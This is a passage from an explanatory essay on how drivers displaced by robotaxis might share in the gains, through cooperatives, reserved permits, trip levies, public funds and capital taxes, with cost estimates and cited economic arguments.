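The economist James Meade explained in 1972 why workers seldom own businesses that need a lot of equipment. Investors can spread their savings across many companies, but workers can't do the same with their jobs. Workers who also put their savings into the firm lose both if it fails. Displaced drivers in a robotaxi cooperative would have no driving jobs left to lose, but their savings would depend on one fleet, in one city, running one developer's software, and would be safer in almost any fund.

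Henry Hansmann argues in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that worker ownership works best when everybody does similar work and wants similar things. Taxi drivers meet both conditions, but in a robotaxi cooperative, mechanics would want more jobs and former drivers bigger payouts. Members who expected to leave soon would also prefer a payout this year to new cars, which the fleet would constantly need if each car lasted five years.

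Permits could make up for the low return. A city that limited the number of robotaxis could reserve some permits for former drivers, who would lease them to Waymo or Tesla. New York did something similar with taxis, reserving about two fifths of its medallions for individual owners, many of whom had to drive their own cabs. If the limit held fares 20 cents a mile above cost, a robotaxi with Waymo's mileage would earn an extra $8,200 a year, and the permit holder could charge up to that much for the lease. The Atlanta drivers' union also wants a limit. But without rules on who holds the permits, the extra income would go to Waymo, because it already has the cars.

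Riders would pay for all of this, and a permit that brought in $8,200 a year would sell for perhaps $80,000. The first holders would gain most. Anyone who later borrowed to buy a permit would be betting, as taxi medallion buyers did, that the city would never allow more cars.

### Owning a little of everything

Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University's business school, proposes spreading ownership through platforms. In *The Future of Work* (Sundararajan, 2017), he argues that people should move from selling their labor to running tiny businesses that own some capital, so that they still have an income when machines take over tasks. His model is Airbnb, where millions of hosts own the space, set the prices and build their own reputations. He suggests that small entrepreneurs might run fleets of autonomous cars or trucks in the same way.

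Sundararajan draws on Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to grow faster than wages. If that is true, people who live only on wages fall steadily behind, and taxing and transferring income reduces the gap without changing its cause. His longer essay, *Crowd-Based Capitalism, Digital Automation, and the Future of Work*, therefore favors policies that spread capital rather than a universal basic income. It proposes tax breaks for platforms that give shares to the people who work through them, freedom for independent workers to bargain together, and a right to take their ratings from one platform to another.

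In the essay, Sundararajan acknowledged that spread-out ownership had emerged in short-term lodging but not in transport, and that he had no firm theory of why. He thought the outcome for cars would depend on how many people give up owning one. If half of car owners did, the other half would keep buying cars that they could rent out in spare hours. If nearly everyone switched to rides on demand, platforms would own the fleets. He also expected driverless cars to appear first on platforms, since a platform can enforce each city's rules, and thought this would favor central ownership. That prediction has held up well so far.

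Airbnb is also a poor guide to robotaxis because Cybercabs are all alike and the network would set the fare. An Airbnb host owns an apartment in a location nobody can copy and decides what to charge.

Ride-hailing companies' offers of stock have so far given drivers little. Juno, a ride-hailing app, launched in New York in 2016 and attracted drivers by promising them stock. Gett, a rival, bought Juno the next year and ended the program, and drivers received small payments. Before Uber went public in 2019, it gave 1.1 million drivers about $300 million in bonuses, an average of about $270 each, and let American drivers use the money to buy stock at the offering price.

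Anybody can buy Alphabet or Tesla shares without a program, but most households own few, and buying enough to replace a wage is hard. A full-time Minnesota driver makes about $28,000 a year for the time spent driving. To replace that by withdrawing 4 percent of savings a year, the driver would need about $700,000. Selling the car for $14,000 and investing the money would provide $560 a year at the same rate.

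### Trip levies and rules that keep a person in the car

A city can tax robotaxi rides no matter who owns the cars. San Francisco has taxed most ride-hailing fares at 3.25 percent since 2020, and the tax applies to driverless companies too. On the average Waymo fare of $19.69, the tax is 64 cents, which goes to public transport and street safety rather than to drivers. In 2024 the city's voters also backed a tax on the revenue of ride-hailing and robotaxi companies, but it never took effect because a competing measure on the same ballot won more votes.

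The clearest precedent for compensating drivers comes from Australia. In 2018, New South Wales added a levy of about A$1 to taxi and ride-hailing trips to help taxi license holders whose licenses had lost value when Uber arrived. The assistance grew to A$905 million and went mainly to license holders, so drivers who rented a taxi by the shift had much less to claim.

An American levy would raise little at first. A dollar on each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would bring in $21 million a year, about $26 for each of the 800,000 drivers Uber had in the United States at the end of 2016. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each giving the same 19 rides a day, the levy would raise $139 million a year, or about $173 a driver.

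A levy also can't both protect drivers and raise much money. On the eight-mile Minnesota trip, a $1 levy adds 12.5 cents a mile. An Ojai already costs slightly more than a driver, so the levy would lead the company to run fewer of them and pay little tax. A $30,000 robotaxi would be $3.60 cheaper than the driver on that trip. It would still be cheaper after a $1 levy, so the levy would raise money steadily but wouldn't keep the driver in work.

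Rules that require a human aboard protect jobs more directly. California's legislature passed such a rule for heavy trucks in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, instead proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she dropped the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature.

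Paying somebody to sit in an Ojai at the Minnesota driver's rate would raise its cost per paid mile from $1.64–$1.85 to $2.37–$2.58, and few companies would do it. Where they did, the operator would be an employee in a company-owned car, so the rule would save a job but no worker-owned capital.

Federal tax law encourages automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at about 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. A 2025 law made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the whole price of new equipment in the first year. On a $125,000 robotaxi, a company with enough profit saves $26,250 in tax right away instead of over six tax years. Getting the savings early is worth about $3,900 at a 10 percent interest rate. A part-time driver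 who uses the car mostly for private trips can't claim the deduction. Taxing labor and equipment more equally would slow only the automation that depends on the tax advantage, and it would need no special tax on robots.

### Public funds and taxes on capital

The public can also own capital through a fund. Alaska has saved part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund spreads its money over thousands of investments, so residents don't depend on one company. Politicians still decide how much to pay out, and the dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

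A fund that held only robotaxi shares would pay each person very little. A tenth of Waymo would be worth $12.6 billion at the company's $126 billion valuation, and a 4 percent return on that would pay each American adult about $1.90 a year. At the same return, a national fund would need around $8.5 trillion to pay every resident $1,000 a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a way to build a national fund in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and the fund would pay all adults. Existing shareholders would in effect pay the tax as the public's stake grew.

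Philip Trammell, an economist, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would make heavier taxes on capital necessary. In the past, other people's savings paid for machines that made workers more productive and raised their wages. The return on each additional machine fell as machines accumulated, which limited how concentrated wealth could become. If machines could do all the work, adding more would no longer raise wages, and returns need not fall.

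Wealth would then grow at roughly the return on capital times the share of that return the owner saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capital earns 10 percent a year, and that rich households save 80 percent of their income while others save 20 percent. The wealth of the rich grows by 8 percent a year and everyone else's by 2 percent, so the ratio between the two quadruples in 25 years. With a 30 percent tax on everyone's capital income, the ratio would still nearly triple. A 75 percent tax on the rich alone would hold it steady. Trammell and Patel therefore want a highly progressive tax on capital, and they want it to be global because a factory that needs no workers can move to wherever taxes are lowest.

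Robotaxis are an exception on that last point. A ride in Atlanta needs a car in Atlanta, so a city can tax trips even if a foreign fund owns the car. The income from the driving software is easier to move, since a developer can collect its license fee in another country.

Critics have disputed both the forecast and the remedy. The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that people will still want things made by other people, which would keep some labor valuable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) that the essay assumes humans will still control such capable machines and keep their property rights. Today's robotaxis also still need remote helpers, cleaners and mechanics, so an argument about the end of labor can't by itself justify a tax on Waymo.

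The older objection is that taxing capital discourages investment. Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley showed in the 1980s that in standard models the best long-run tax on capital is zero, because workers eventually earn less when they have less equipment. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning (2020) found that this result does not hold in some of those models. Full automation would weaken the argument further, since there would be few wages left to protect. But a tax that slowed investment would still leave a smaller economy to share. Taxes on consumption avoid some of that damage by charging rich people when they spend, but they do less to limit the power of owning companies, which people can exercise without spending anything.

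### The case for leaving ownership alone

None of these measures is obviously better for drivers than letting companies buy the cars. Companies that buy robotaxis take over the risk that the vehicles wear out or go out of date. Programs that help drivers buy Cybercabs would put that risk back on drivers while the cars are changing fastest.

Riders would also save about $65 million over the 18 million trips in Minnesota's records if competition passed on the whole $3.60 that a $30,000 robotaxi saves on the Minnesota trip. The drivers' loss is smaller than their pay, because many would find other work. Someone who earns $13.89 an hour after costs and moves to a job at $14 loses little money. But drivers would lose flexibility. M. Keith Chen and colleagues found in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019) that Uber drivers get more than twice as much benefit from their arrangement as they would from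 one with less flexible hours.

Help aimed at one trade is also arbitrary. A reserved permit would compensate a taxi driver but not a translator or cashier who lost work to software. Unemployment insurance, wage subsidies or cash payments would reach all of them, and general taxes could fund them without a government deciding who should own which machine.

The argument depends on competition, and the evidence is mixed. In San Francisco, Waymo's prices fell in the second half of 2025 while Uber's and Lyft's rose. But in a June white paper, Uber (2026) recommended a "hybrid network" of drivers and robotaxis, which would keep its own app at the center. If ownership is left alone and one or two companies end up setting fares, those companies would keep the savings that riders were supposed to get. Opening the market to more fleets and limiting exclusive contracts would address that problem more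 directly than handing out cars.
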